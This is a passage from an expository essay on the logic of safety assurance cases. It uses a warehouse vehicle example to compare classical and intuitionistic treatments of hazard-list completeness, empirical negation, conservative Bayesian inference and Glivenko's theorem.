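An example with invented figures shows what each completeness claim requires. A driverless vehicle carries pallets along a warehouse aisle. The floor is wet or dry, the load is light or heavy, and a person is present or absent, which makes eight circumstances. The vehicle travels at 2 metres per second and takes 0.3 seconds to apply its brakes, so it covers 0.6 metres before it starts to slow. If it then slows by *a* metres per second every second, it needs another 2/*a* metres to stop.

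The vehicle's scanner detects a person at 3 metres and the rack at the end of the aisle at 6 metres. We can therefore define S(c) as the positive claim that the vehicle stops within 3 metres when a person is present and within 6 metres when nobody is.

| Floor and load | Value of *a* | Stopping distance | Person present (limit 3 m) | Person absent (limit 6 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, light | 2.5 | 1.4 m | Safe | Safe |
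| Dry, heavy | 2.0 | 1.6 m | Safe | Safe |
| Wet, light | 1.25 | 2.2 m | Safe | Safe |
| Wet, heavy | 0.8 | 3.1 m | Unsafe | Safe |

The engineers have listed two hazards, a wet floor and a heavy load. The vehicle stops in time with either alone, but when both occur and a person is present, it stops 10 centimetres too late. The premise "if the floor is wet, the vehicle is safe" is therefore false. The engineers then limit the speed to 1.5 metres per second whenever the floor is wet and the load is heavy. This reduces the stopping distance to 1.9 metres and makes the vehicle safe in all eight circumstances.

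Six of the eight have at least one of the hazards. The other two have a dry floor and a light load, and the completeness claims differ there. The weak claim is that if the vehicle is unsafe, the floor is wet or the load is heavy. The strong claim requires evidence that the vehicle is safe on a dry floor with a light load, which the first row of the table provides. A team that had tested the vehicle only with a hazard present would not have that row. From the weak claim, an intuitionist could then conclude only that the vehicle is "not unsafe" in the most ordinary conditions, while a classical logician could conclude that it is safe, even though no one had tested it there.

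With the full table, the choice of logic makes no difference. Anyone can settle whether S(c) holds by comparing two numbers, so excluded middle for S(c) is justified in each of the eight circumstances.

The comparison is this easy because the table gives rounded distances. An intuitionist does not accept that every exact distance is either at most 3 metres or greater than 3 metres, since a distance could agree with 3 to as many decimal places as anyone has measured. But every distance is either less than 3 metres or greater than 2.9 metres, and an accurate enough measurement will establish one or the other. Engineers can therefore always reach a decision if they treat any distance that might exceed 2.9 metres as unsafe, and they would normally leave such a margin anyway.

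### An oily floor

One morning a hose leaks oil onto the floor, a hazard nobody had listed. The value of *a* falls to 0.4, and a vehicle with a light load now needs 5.6 metres to stop. If a person is standing 3 metres away, the vehicle hits them.

Both completeness claims are false in this circumstance. The weak claim is false because the vehicle is unsafe even though the floor is not wet and the load is not heavy. The strong claim is that the floor is wet, the load is heavy or the vehicle is safe, and none of these is true. Defining "safe" as "no collision" would not have helped, because it is also false that every collision involves a listed hazard. The engineers would have reached a false conclusion by valid reasoning in either logic, whichever completeness claim they had accepted.

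The engineers' mistake was to treat every floor that is not wet as if it were the clean, dry concrete on which they had tested the brakes. This was not a misuse of excluded middle, because "the floor is wet or not wet" is true even of the oily floor, and a moisture sensor can establish which. The strong claim requires a reason to believe that the vehicle is safe on *any* floor that is not wet, so using it might have led someone to notice the mistake, though not necessarily.

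The engineers could make their list depend less on foresight by describing the hazard by its effect. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle stops within 3 metres if *a* is at least 0.84. The hazard "the vehicle cannot brake at this rate" covers water, oil, ice and causes nobody has thought of. The vehicle could measure its braking during routine stops and slow down when the result gets worse, but it cannot measure the grip of a floor it has not reached. The scanner might also fail to detect the person, so the new list still needs a claim that it is complete.

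Bloomfield and Rushby discuss oversights like the oily floor under a phrase of the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, "unknown knowns", meaning presuppositions that people do not realise they are making. Once a reviewer has noticed one, the developers can turn it into an explicit claim, such as "the floor is free of oil", and support it with cleaning and inspection records. For the doubts that remain, Bloomfield and Rushby derive an upper limit on the probability that the top claim C is false:

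*P(not-C) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)*

The first term is the probability that something is missing from an argument step. The other terms concern the evidence and the justifications of the steps. A suspicion that the hazard list omits some kind of floor would belong in the first term. But the derivation assumes that the developers have correctly identified all the remaining doubts, so the limit on the damage from an incomplete hazard list depends on the list of doubts being complete.

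### How far the 2022 remark holds

Cassano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of objection to an argument step. A critic may accept a rule in general but deny that it applies in this case. In their example, the rule that a waiting train will eventually get a green signal and depart does not apply if the driver cannot see the signal. A critic may also reject the rule altogether, as intuitionists do with excluded middle. Cassano and colleagues want a safety argument to record only the first kind, because the second concerns the logic in which the argument is written.

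Bloomfield and Rushby's remark combines the two. Their reason is that we cannot know whether the list of hazards is complete, which is the problem of the oily floor. That problem makes the completeness claim doubtful in any logic, and a classical logician is no more entitled than an intuitionist to assert a premise that might well be false. So an uncertain premise does not make a hazard decomposition non-intuitionistic.

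They are nevertheless right that such a step can bring in excluded middle by accident. This happens when "safe" is a positive claim, the engineers have established only the weak completeness claim, and they cannot independently settle whether the system is safe in a given circumstance. The mistake is easy to overlook because the finished step looks like Rushby's axiom and contains no negation.

Checking whether a hazard decomposition relies on excluded middle takes less work than the advice to use classical logic suggests. The reviewer first checks whether the case defines safety as the absence of something. If it does, the weak completeness claim is enough. Otherwise, she asks for evidence that the system is safe when none of the listed hazards is present. For the vehicle, that evidence would be the brake test on a dry floor with a light load, and she could then ask what kind of dry floor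 it was.

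## What "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe" says

Before the hose leaked, the engineers could truthfully have told an assessor that they knew of no circumstances in which the warehouse vehicle was unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the result of a hazard decomposition in almost the same words. They write that because nobody can know that a hazard list is complete, engineers say "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe" rather than argue that the system is safe in all circumstances. This claim is easy to mistake for a stronger one, and the assessor needs to know how much it commits the engineers to.

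### Four readings

As before, S(c) means that the system is safe in circumstance c. U(c) means that it is unsafe in c, and K stands for "the engineers know that".

| Reading | What it states | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Shown safe | The engineers have shown that the vehicle is safe in every circumstance | K(for every c, S(c)) |
| Known not unsafe | They know that there is no circumstance in which it is unsafe | K(for no c, U(c)) |
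| Not known to be unsafe | They do not know that there is a circumstance in which it is unsafe | not K(for some c, U(c)) |
| No known case | There is no particular circumstance in which they know it to be unsafe | for no c, K(U(c)) |

Each reading implies the one below it. If the vehicle is safe in every circumstance, there are no circumstances where it is unsafe. If engineers know that there are no such circumstances, they cannot also know that there are some. And if they do not know that there are some, they cannot know of a particular one.

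Classical logic makes the two strong readings, "shown safe" and "known not unsafe", equivalent because it allows double negations to be removed. Intuitionistic logic does so only if "safe" is a suitable negative claim. The two weak readings, "not known to be unsafe" and "no known case", are equivalent in intuitionistic logic but not in classical logic, because an intuitionist must be able to produce an example before asserting that one exists. Someone who has never examined the vehicle can truthfully assert both weak readings, but neither logic leads from a weak reading to a strong one.

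Bloomfield and Rushby's sentence literally means "no known case". A hazard decomposition is supposed to establish at least "known not unsafe". It does so if the engineers can justify the weak completeness claim, that the vehicle is unsafe only when a listed hazard is present. Otherwise, they have established only "no known case".

The intuitionistic treatment of "some" can work against the assessor. Suppose the vehicle hits a rack and its data recorder fails. The engineers now know that the vehicle is unsafe in some circumstance, but they can't say which. Classically, "not known to be unsafe" is now false. A strict intuitionist might not accept "some circumstance is unsafe" without a description of the circumstance, so the manufacturer could keep reporting that it knew of none. One could reply that the crash identifies the circumstance, but "whatever the conditions were at 10:40" is little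 help to anyone trying to avoid them. It is better for the assessor to ask whether the engineers have any evidence against the claim that the vehicle is safe in every circumstance, because both logics allow someone to refute a general claim without describing a counterexample.

Word order also matters with "shown safe". A team might test eight combinations of floor, load and people, show that the vehicle is safe in each, and happen to have covered every circumstance. For every c, they would then know S(c). But they would not know that the vehicle was safe in every circumstance unless they also knew that there were only eight.

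### Before and after the leak

Kripke's stages of investigation show how the weak readings differ from a proof. Suppose there are two stages, one before the oil leak and one after it. Let U be the claim that the vehicle needs more than 3 metres to stop on an oily floor. The collision establishes U.

| Statement | Before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| U | Does not hold | Holds |
| Not-U, in the intuitionistic sense | Does not hold | Does not hold |
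| "Nobody has established U" | True | False |

The statement in the last row lapses when the evidence arrives, even though the engineers made it truthfully and the vehicle has not changed. Both weak readings lapse in the same way. An intuitionistic not-U cannot lapse, because it holds at a stage only if U holds neither then nor at any later stage. The collision therefore means that not-U did not hold even before the leak. More generally, whatever holds at one stage of a Kripke model holds at every later stage, a property logicians call heredity.

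The model has only one possible future, which contains the collision, so not-not-U holds from the start. We can remove this side effect by adding a second possible future in which a brake test shows that the vehicle stops in time on oil.

Heredity is also an idealisation, because it assumes that evidence only accumulates. Engineers sometimes have to withdraw evidence, for instance when they find that a test used the wrong version of the controller. A safety certificate based on a constructive proof can then lapse too, because a premise of the proof is no longer supported.

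### A "not" for missing evidence

An assessor may want the safety case to report that nobody has established U. But intuitionistic logic has no direct way to write this, since "not-U" means that U leads to a contradiction. De and Omori illustrate the problem in *More on Empirical Negation* with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody had proved or refuted when they wrote. If we put "the conjecture is not decided" into intuitionistic logic, it becomes the far stronger claim that nobody could ever decide it. In the same way, an engineer who wrote "not-U" for "we have no evidence of U" would be claiming that such evidence could never appear.

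In De and Omori's other, non-mathematical example, someone spends a day counting the leaves in a garden and arrives at ten thousand, but has miscounted. On the intuitionistic account, "there are not ten thousand leaves" requires a method that turns any evidence for ten thousand leaves into an absurdity such as 0 = 1. De and Omori see no way to turn a miscount into such an absurdity. The same is true of brake tests, which can mislead without contradicting arithmetic.

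The simplest remedy would be to add a second negation that holds at every stage where the claim does not. De and Omori explain in *Classical and Empirical Negation in Subintuitionistic Logic* why this fails. The new negation would hold before the leak but not after it, which breaks heredity. Forbidding any stage from having a different later stage would restore heredity, but the result would be classical logic.

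Michael De had earlier proposed tying the negation to one fixed stage, the present. He called it *empirical negation*, and De and Omori write it with the sign ∼:

*∼A holds at a stage exactly when A does not hold at the present stage.*

They read ∼A as "there is not sufficient evidence at present that A". If ∼A holds at one stage, it holds at all of them, so it satisfies heredity. In the model above, if the present is the stage before the leak, ∼U holds at both stages. After the leak, U also holds because the vehicle overruns on oil, while ∼U still holds because it refers to the time of the report, when nobody had evidence of this.

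The philosopher Timothy Williamson objected that any genuine negation must rule out "A and ∼A" in the ordinary intuitionistic sense. If ∼ did so, ∼A would imply not-A, and the new negation would be at least as strong as the old one. De and Omori reply that present evidence can never support both A and ∼A, and that this is enough conflict for ∼ to count as a negation. Later evidence can support both, because someone may establish A and still acknowledge that it lacked support before. This is clearly the right result for a safety file, since an accident investigator has to record both facts.

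### The axioms and the missing step

De and Omori start from the usual intuitionistic axioms for "and", "or" and "if", and the rule that allows B to be inferred from A and "if A, then B". They add two axioms and a rule for ∼:

- A or ∼A.
- If ∼A, then (if ∼∼A, then B), for any B whatever.
- From "A or B", infer "if ∼A, then B".

The first is excluded middle for present evidence, which either supports A sufficiently or does not. An intuitionist can accept it if we can tell which by checking the file. Under the second, anything follows if the evidence for A is both sufficient and insufficient. The third must be a rule that applies only to an "or" statement that present evidence already supports. It would fail as an axiom because A might be established later. "A or B" would then be true and ∼A would still hold, even if nobody had any evidence for B.

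With these axioms one can prove that ∼∼A implies A, so double negation elimination holds for ∼. This rule and excluded middle still fail for the intuitionistic "not". The result for ∼ does not help the engineers show that the press is safe, because ∼∼A means that present evidence establishes A. To use the rule, they would already need to have established that the press is safe.

The reverse implication, from A to ∼∼A, is not provable. It would mean that anything established at some later stage is established now. This turns out to be just what engineers need to get from "we have no evidence of U" to "not-U":

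1. ∼U. (Present evidence does not establish U.)
2. If U, then ∼∼U. (If U is ever established, present evidence already establishes it.)
3. If ∼∼U, then anything follows, by line 1 and the second axiom.
4. If U, then anything follows, by lines 2 and 3.
5. So U leads to a contradiction, which is what not-U means.

Line 1 is a fact about the file, while line 2 is the claim that the engineers' search would have found any problem by now. The reactor argument about adequate tests in the last section relied on a similar claim. A hazard analysis has to support line 2, and changing the logic cannot replace that analysis. Empirical negation is useful because it separates the two lines, so nobody can present the first as if it included the second.

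Someone also has to decide whose evidence counts as present. A driver may have reported a skid on oil to the maintenance office, but the people who wrote the safety case never heard about it. De and Omori consider the related difficulty that people may be unsure what their own evidence amounts to. They replace the single present stage with a set of candidates and let ∼A hold if at least one of them fails to support A. This leaves the logic unchanged. If they instead required every candidate to fail to support A, excluded middle for present evidence would no longer be valid. The cautious course for a safety case follows this stricter requirement, since it is to report "no evidence of U" only if no plausible reading of the company's records supports U.

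De and Omori also give axioms for the same negation over weaker logics that do not assume heredity, so a claim that holds now may fail at a later stage. This suits engineering in one respect. An assessor who establishes today that the brake holds cannot carry that conclusion forward to next year if the evidence might be withdrawn. In these logics the implication "if ∼∼A, then A" is no longer valid, although one can still infer A from ∼∼A at the present stage.

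### The closed-world assumption

A passenger who finds no 3:15 train in the timetable concludes that no train leaves at 3:15. This inference relies on the *closed-world assumption*, that whatever is not on record is false. The assumption is reasonable for a timetable because the railway decides which trains run and lists them all. That justification does not apply to a hazard log, because nobody decides which hazards exist.

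Many logic programs apply the assumption through *negation as failure*, which treats a statement as not holding when the program fails to prove it. Bloomfield and colleagues contrast this with strict negation, which requires a proof that the statement is false. If the program can prove neither that the floor is oily nor that it is not, negation as failure accepts both "not oily" and "not not-oily", where the first "not" in each means only that a proof is missing. Strict negation would accept neither.

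Negation as failure resembles empirical negation in that both mean a proof is missing, but they differ when new evidence arrives. If someone adds the collision to the program's facts, the program withdraws "not U" and everything it inferred from that. ∼U stays true after the collision because it concerns the evidence on the earlier date. An assessor needs both kinds of record, one to show the present state of the case and the other to show what its authors knew when they signed it.

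The choice of negation matters most in a rule such as:

*If not unsafe, then safe.*

Under strict negation, the rule applies only after someone has refuted "unsafe", but under negation as failure it applies even to a vehicle that nobody has tested. In the second case, the less the engineers investigate, the more easily they can certify the vehicle. Bloomfield and his co-authors avoid this problem for defeaters when they translate their rules into answer set programming, a form of logic programming that has both negations. In their translation, a challenged claim stands only if the defeater is strictly false, which preserves their rule that an uninvestigated doubt blocks the claim.

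In a footnote, they identify a situation in which "unsupported" acts like "false". If the top claim is "the system is safe" and the argument leaves it unsupported, the question is still open and the developers have more work to do. If the top claim is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", an outsider can treat "unsupported" as "false", because an argument that leaves its conclusion unsupported has not established it. Excluded middle is harmless for this second claim because it is about the evidence rather than the system. The claim can also become true when the developers finish their work, so an assessor who rejects it today has not found the system unsafe.

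### Indefeasibility

Engineers always have to rely on a search that might have missed something, so they need a standard for when to stop. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility the stopping condition for both building and assessing a case. The search can end when the case's authors are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

The idea comes from attempts to define knowledge. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, retells Bertrand Russell's example of Alice, who sees a clock showing two o'clock and believes that it is two. Her belief is justified, but it is true only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Rushby comments that in an assurance case Alice would be at fault for not considering that the clock might be faulty. Edmund Gettier published further examples in 1963, and philosophers responded with many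 proposals for what a justified true belief needs to count as knowledge. One was that the justification should be indefeasible, meaning that no new evidence could change the belief. Rushby paraphrases another author as saying that "what you don't know can't hurt you" if your belief is indefeasibly justified.

Whether this is enough to get from "no known case" to "known not unsafe" depends on how strictly one reads it. If no evidence at all could overturn the claim, then no later stage of the investigation contains a discovery like the oily floor. The same condition on later stages makes an intuitionistic "not" permanent. An assessor who knew that the condition held would know that the system is not unsafe, but showing that it holds is as hard as showing that the hazard list is complete.

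Rushby adopts a weaker version that he considers more realistic, in which "we cannot imagine any" new evidence that would change our belief. The authors can check this, but "we know of no doubt that would change our minds" has the same form as the sentence it was supposed to improve on, "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". The engineers who tested the vehicle could have said either sentence on the morning of the leak. Bloomfield and colleagues concede the point in passing when they write that a judgement of indefeasibility may rest on hazard analysis, "which can never be declared perfect".

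Indefeasibility therefore moves the gap from the vehicle's circumstances to the doubts of the people who examined it. This is still an improvement, because a doubt can concern the evidence or the reasoning as well as the hazards, so the engineers have to search more widely. An assessor can also judge their search by who took part, what they questioned and how they answered, even though she can't inspect circumstances that nobody thought of.

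### Hours without a failure

One way to give "no known case" a number is to count how long the system has run without a failure. As with the controller that had run for 10,000 hours, such a record on its own gives only about even odds of another run as long. A simple calculation leads to the same figure. Suppose that we regard every hourly failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, and that the hours are independent. The chance of n hours without a failure is then 1/(n + 1), so after n such hours the chance of m more is:

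*(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)*

For a vehicle that has run for 1,000 hours, this gives a 50% chance of another 1,000, but only 9% for another 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that engineers would have to test for around 115,000 years to support the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A thousand copies running at once would still need more than a century.

Yet regulators certify airliners, and the airliners are very safe. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this by the confidence that engineers have in a design before they test it. Let P₀ be the probability that the system contains no critical fault, and let q be the hourly probability of a failure if it does contain one. The 2022 report by Bloomfield and Rushby gives the chance of surviving n hours as:

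*P₀ + (1 − P₀) × (1 − q)ⁿ*

A system with no critical fault never has a critical failure, so the first term does not shrink as n grows. If the engineers are 90% confident that there is no such fault, the chance of surviving for any length of time is at least 90%. But a manufacturer that builds ten types of aircraft, with 90% confidence in each, can expect one of them to have a fault, so the second term matters too.

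The second term depends on q, which nobody knows. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, a method developed by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, deals with this by using whichever value makes the prediction worst. A large fault would probably have shown itself already, and a very small one will probably stay hidden for the period in question. The worst fault lies between them. For 95% prior confidence, 1,000 hours of failure-free operation and a prediction for the next 10,000, the worst value of q is about 1 in 4,100. A vehicle with that fault has a 78.4% chance of surviving the first 1,000 hours and a 6.9% chance of surviving all 11,000. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the vehicle survives the next 10,000 is then:

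*(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.069) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.784) ≈ 0.964*

The same calculation for other levels of prior confidence gives the following minimum chances of 10,000 hours without a failure.

| Confidence that there is no critical fault | With no operating record | After 1,000 failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% |
| 95% | 95% | 96% |

This agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby's statement that, at 95% confidence, n failure-free hours make another 10 × n likely. In the last two rows, the operating record adds only one to three percentage points to the confidence the engineers had at the start. Their report that they know of no failure therefore gives little reassurance unless the assurance case behind it is good. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the method needs prior confidence above 90% to give useful results, and they expect people to reach that figure by overall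 judgement rather than calculation.

Prior confidence can still greatly reduce the testing needed. The chance of failure on a single demand is q × (1 − P₀), where q is now measured per demand instead of per hour. According to Rushby, early nuclear regulators seem to have assumed that a protection system was faulty, and required tests to show that it failed on fewer than one demand in a thousand. If they had accepted 90% confidence in its design, tests showing fewer than one failure in a hundred demands would have supported the same one-in-a-thousand figure.

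An operator's first prediction has to cover only the first six months or so, when few aircraft are in service, rather than the whole life of the fleet. This helps because flight tests may amount to only about a thousand flights, while all the aircraft of one type may make a hundred million or more. If those months pass without a failure, they become part of the record and support a prediction for a larger fleet. Rushby calls this bootstrapping. It requires people to report and investigate incidents honestly. Bloomfield and Rushby blame the design faults that caused two fatal Boeing 737 Max crashes on the company's departures from established safety requirements and on weak oversight by the regulator. They conclude that their methods cannot work without a genuine safety culture.

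The formulas also apply only if future hours resemble past ones. A thousand hours on clean concrete provide very little evidence about safety in a warehouse that has just installed leaky hydraulic equipment.

### Adding up the doubts

The prior confidence has to come from the assurance case. The 2022 report by Bloomfield and Rushby offers a way to estimate it, using the limit on P(not-C) from the last section, where C is the top claim. They derive the limit by splitting the probability into cases. Some of their intermediate lines use the probability that two things are both true where they need the probability of one given the other, but a shorter argument gives the same result:

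1. If every step is deductive, the steps fit together, and all the premises are true, then C is true.
2. So if C is false, at least one of these conditions fails.
3. The tool guarantees that the steps fit together.
4. So if C is false, either a step has a gap, or something is wrong with the evidence or with the justification of a step.
5. The probability that at least one of several things is true is at most the sum of their probabilities.

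Line 5 holds even if the doubts are not independent, which makes the limit easy to use. Suppose the engineers record four doubts about the warehouse vehicle (the probabilities are invented).

| Doubt | Kind | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list omits a kind of floor | Deductiveness | 2% |
| The brake tests used pallets that were too light | Evidential | 1% |
| The scanner's test log is inaccurate | Evidential | 0.5% |
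| The reasons for the speed limit are inadequate | Interior | 0.5% |
| **Total** | | **4%** |

The probability that the top claim is false is then at most 4%, so the engineers can be at least 96% confident in it. If the claim is that the vehicle has no critical fault, this is enough for conservative Bayesian inference. The engineers may have accepted each doubt as too small to matter on its own, but fifty doubts of 0.2% would add up to the whole 10% that the method allows. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask developers to monitor the cumulative effect of minor doubts. They exclude from the sum any suspicion that a reasoning step is wrong, rather than just badly explained, and require developers to resolve it before they accept the case.

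The result is very sensitive to the first line of the table, which is also the hardest to estimate. Suppose the company has built forty earlier vehicles, and operators later discovered an unlisted hazard in four of them. That record suggests 10% instead of 2%. The total would then rise to 12% and the guaranteed confidence would fall to 88%, below the level at which a failure-free record becomes useful, even if the engineers had learned nothing new about this vehicle.

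The limit assumes that the list of doubts is complete. This in effect applies the closed-world assumption, because a doubt that nobody has thought of adds zero to the total. Bloomfield and Rushby hope to use historical experience to improve the estimates. An entry for unlisted doubts, based on how often earlier hazard lists proved incomplete, would at least replace that zero with a number that someone can check.

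## Whether the choice of logic changes the verdict

Suppose two assessors receive the same safety case, with the same evidence and the same accepted doubts, but one reasons classically and the other intuitionistically. If every step has the basic form that Assurance 2.0 prescribes, they will accept the same claims. They can disagree only if a premise has more logical structure than that form allows, or if the developers argue by refutation.

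### Cases made of definite clauses

The basic form is the definite clause, such as "if S and C1 and C2 and C3, then the system is safe". A method called forward chaining finds what follows from a set of such rules. It starts with a list of the claims that the assessors accept from evidence or as assumptions, adds the conclusion of any rule whose conditions are all on the list, and repeats until no rule adds anything. In the control-system example, suppose that the assessors accept the side-claim S and the subclaims C1 and C2, but the fault-tree analysis for C3 is missing. Forward chaining then never reaches "the system is safe", because C3 is not on the list.

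A short proof shows that neither logic can derive any further claims.

1. Intuitionistic logic can derive every claim on the final list, because forward chaining only joins accepted claims with "and" and applies rules to them.
2. Classical logic can derive whatever intuitionistic logic can.
3. Now treat every claim on the final list as true and every other claim as false.
4. Every rule is then true. If all of a rule's conditions are true, they are on the list, so forward chaining has added the conclusion too. If a condition is false, the rule is true because classical logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false.
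5. So for any claim that is not on the list, there is a way to make all the premises true and the claim false. Classical logic therefore cannot derive that claim.

In the example, line 3 makes C3 and "the system is safe" false. This means only that the premises leave open the possibility that the system is unsafe.

The agreement extends to some rules with an "or". In a *geometric* rule, the conditions and the conclusion may contain "and", "or" and "some", but not "if", "not" or "all", although the rule as a whole may apply to all circumstances. If a set of geometric rules classically implies another geometric rule, it also implies it intuitionistically. *No speedup for geometric theories* (Rathjen, 2021) shows that one can convert the classical proof into an intuitionistic one in feasibly many steps.

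This explains why the choice of logic affects the two completeness claims for a hazard list differently. The strong claim, "a listed hazard is present or the system is safe", is geometric, so the same conclusions follow from it in both logics. The weak claim, "if the system is not safe, a listed hazard is present", has a "not" in its condition, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Avoiding the words "not" and "or" is not enough to guarantee agreement. Consider two premises about the press:

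- If it is true that the motor stops if the guard opens, then the press is safe.
- If the guard opens, then the press is safe.

Classical logic lets us conclude that the press is safe. If the guard opens, the second premise applies. If it does not open, "the motor stops if the guard opens" is true because its condition is false, so the first premise applies. This reasoning uses excluded middle for "the guard opens", which intuitionistic logic does not assume, so an intuitionist can conclude only that the press is not unsafe.

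In *Correspondences between Classical, Intuitionistic and Uniform Provability*, Nadathur identified the inference rules responsible for such differences. A classical proof that never proves an "if" statement, and never reasons by cases from an "or", can always be replaced by an intuitionistic one. Proving a "not" statement counts as proving an "if" statement, because "not A" means that if A holds, a contradiction follows. Proofs from definite clauses need neither kind of step. Clarissa/ASCE would also treat "the motor stops if the guard opens" as a single unit, so it would not draw the classical conclusion about the press. A developer could still draw that conclusion when writing the justification for a step.

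### Two doubtful arguments for one claim

Rushby's version of the control-system case in PVS contains an argument that the two assessors would disagree about. Reviewers worried that hazards H2 and H3 might occur together, so the developers added this combination as a separate hazard. They argued that the system handled it because they had developed the primary and secondary protection systems to the required standards. The reviewers doubted that meeting the standards for each system in isolation was enough. The developers then pointed out that a similar system had handled a similar hazard, but the reviewers doubted that it was similar enough.

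In the end, both sides agreed that the two doubts were not both justified, and PVS again proved that the system was safe. Let D1 and D2 be the doubts, and let H be the claim that the system handles the combined hazard. Leaving out the conditions that nobody disputed, the premises are:

- If not D1, then H.
- If not D2, then H.
- Not (D1 and D2).

In classical logic, the last premise means that at least one doubt is unjustified, and H follows. In intuitionistic logic, the premises yield only not-not-H, as with the two brake channels. PVS gives no warning because it uses classical logic.

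In PVS each doubt is simply true or false, so excluded middle is harmless, and H follows in each of the three cases that the last premise permits. But D2 is the doubt that the earlier system was too different, and there may be no method for settling that. The intuitionistic assessor would then withhold approval until the developers said which of their two arguments was sound. This seems too strict, since developers offer two independent arguments because they are not certain of either. If there is good evidence that the doubts are not both justified, the classical verdict is reasonable. In either logic, the assessor should examine that evidence closely, because the whole argument depends on it.

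### The rule for exact defeaters

Developers also use refutation when they argue against exact defeaters. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rule, a claim A is true when its exact defeater, "not A", is false. This is double negation elimination. The developers may attach an exact defeater to any claim, so the rule also provides excluded middle. For example, the negation of "the guard is closed or it is not closed" leads to a contradiction in both logics, so the developers can refute this exact defeater without examining the press. The rule then makes the original claim true, even if the press has no sensor to detect whether the guard is closed.

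### Glivenko's theorem

The two assessors' disagreement does not grow with each use of excluded middle in a long case, because of a theorem that Valery Glivenko published in 1929. The theorem applies to propositional logic, which covers "and", "or", "if" and "not", but not "all" and "some". *Glivenko's theorems from an ecumenical perspective* (Pereira, Barroso-Nascimento and Pimentel, 2026) states that if a formula A is provable in classical propositional logic, then not-not-A is provable in intuitionistic propositional logic. The converse also holds, because classical logic can remove the two negations.

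*Yet Another Proof of Glivenko's Theorem* (Sánchez Terraf, 2015) proves the theorem by showing that a classical propositional proof needs at most one step that assumes "not A", derives a contradiction and concludes A. Another proof, applied to an argument that the press is safe, runs as follows.

1. A classical argument from the premises to "safe" uses only finitely many instances of excluded middle. If we add these to the premises, the argument becomes intuitionistic.
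2. Each instance is at least not false, since not-not-(A or not-A) is provable without any classical principle.
3. If A and B together imply C, then not-not-A and not-not-B together imply not-not-C. To see this, suppose not-C. Then A and B cannot both hold. So if A held, B would be false, which contradicts not-not-B. Hence A is false, which contradicts not-not-A.
4. Applying line 3 to all the premises, including the added ones, gives "not-not-safe".

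So if there is a classical propositional argument for "the press is safe", there is a constructive argument for "the press is not unsafe" from the same premises. Line 3 also shows that the developers can reach this conclusion even if they have established only that each premise is "not false". Double negations don't add up the way doubts do, so the intuitionist's conclusion is equally strong whether the classical argument uses excluded middle once or a hundred times.

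Bloomfield and colleagues state that an assurance argument uses only propositional logic, so the theorem covers every argument as their tool represents it. The choice of logic affects only whether the intuitionistic assessor may infer "safe" from "not unsafe" at the top of the case. If the case defines safety as the absence of harm, she may infer this, and the verdicts agree.

### Unbounded circumstances

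The tool treats "the press is safe at all speeds" as a single claim, but the reasoning behind it involves "all", which Glivenko's theorem does not cover. Suppose a press has infinitely many possible settings, and the engineers test one new setting each day. Every setting will eventually be tested, and every test will succeed. Let S(c) mean that the engineers have established that setting c is safe, and treat the days as Kripke's stages of investigation.

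For any given setting, S(c) will hold from some day onwards, so not-S(c) never holds. Hence not-not-S(c) holds for every c from the beginning. But there is no day on which the engineers have finished, so "S(c) for every c" never holds. In intuitionistic logic, this means that its negation holds on every day. We can therefore consistently assert both of the following:

- There is no setting at which the press is unsafe.
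- It is not the case that the press is safe at every setting.

In classical logic, these contradict each other. The intuitionistic assessor can accept the first but still be unable to accept even "it is not false that the press is safe at every setting". That inference needs the *double negation shift*, a principle that lets the two negations move from inside "for every c" to outside it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding this principle to intuitionistic logic with "all" and "some" restores Glivenko's result.

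If there are finitely many circumstances, such as the eight for the warehouse vehicle, line 3 of the proof above is enough to move the negations. Engineers can often avoid the problem when there are infinitely many, too. For example, they can show that stopping distance increases with speed and then test the highest speed, which establishes S(c) for every speed without any double negation. The limit matters more for a car on public roads, where the circumstances have no obvious bound and the developers may have only a hazard list to cover them.

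### The negations in Clarissa/ASCE

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) explains how Clarissa/ASCE can export a case to s(CASP), a system for answer set programming. Each claim becomes a statement that an object has a property in an environment, for example that the ArduCopter drone's software is fit for purpose in its intended environment. The argument steps become rules, and the evidence becomes facts. s(CASP) then works backwards from the top claim to look for a proof. If there is none, the user can query the negation of the top claim to find out why, for example because a defeater is unresolved.

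Answer set programming has both negation as failure and strict negation, which Aguado, Cabalar and colleagues call default and explicit negation in *Revisiting Explicit Negation in Answer Set Programming* (2019). Explicit negation is classical only in that two explicit negations cancel out, although many authors, including Bloomfield and colleagues, call it "classical". Excluded middle fails, because a program may support neither "the floor is oily" nor its explicit negation. Without this gap, the tool could not represent a claim as "unsupported". So although Bloomfield and Rushby recommend classical logic, their tool exports cases to a system whose basic negation does not obey it.

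In practice, the choice of logic does not affect which claims the tool accepts. Solvers normally treat the explicit negation of a claim as a separate claim and only require that the two not both be true. Bloomfield and colleagues' translation uses only this kind of negation in its rules, including those for exact defeaters, so all the rules are definite clauses. As long as the rules do not conflict, classical and intuitionistic logic derive the same claims from them. Marking a defeater as exact still introduces double negation elimination, but as a premise. The assessor can disagree with that premise, but changing the solver's logic would not remove it.

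### Here-and-there logic

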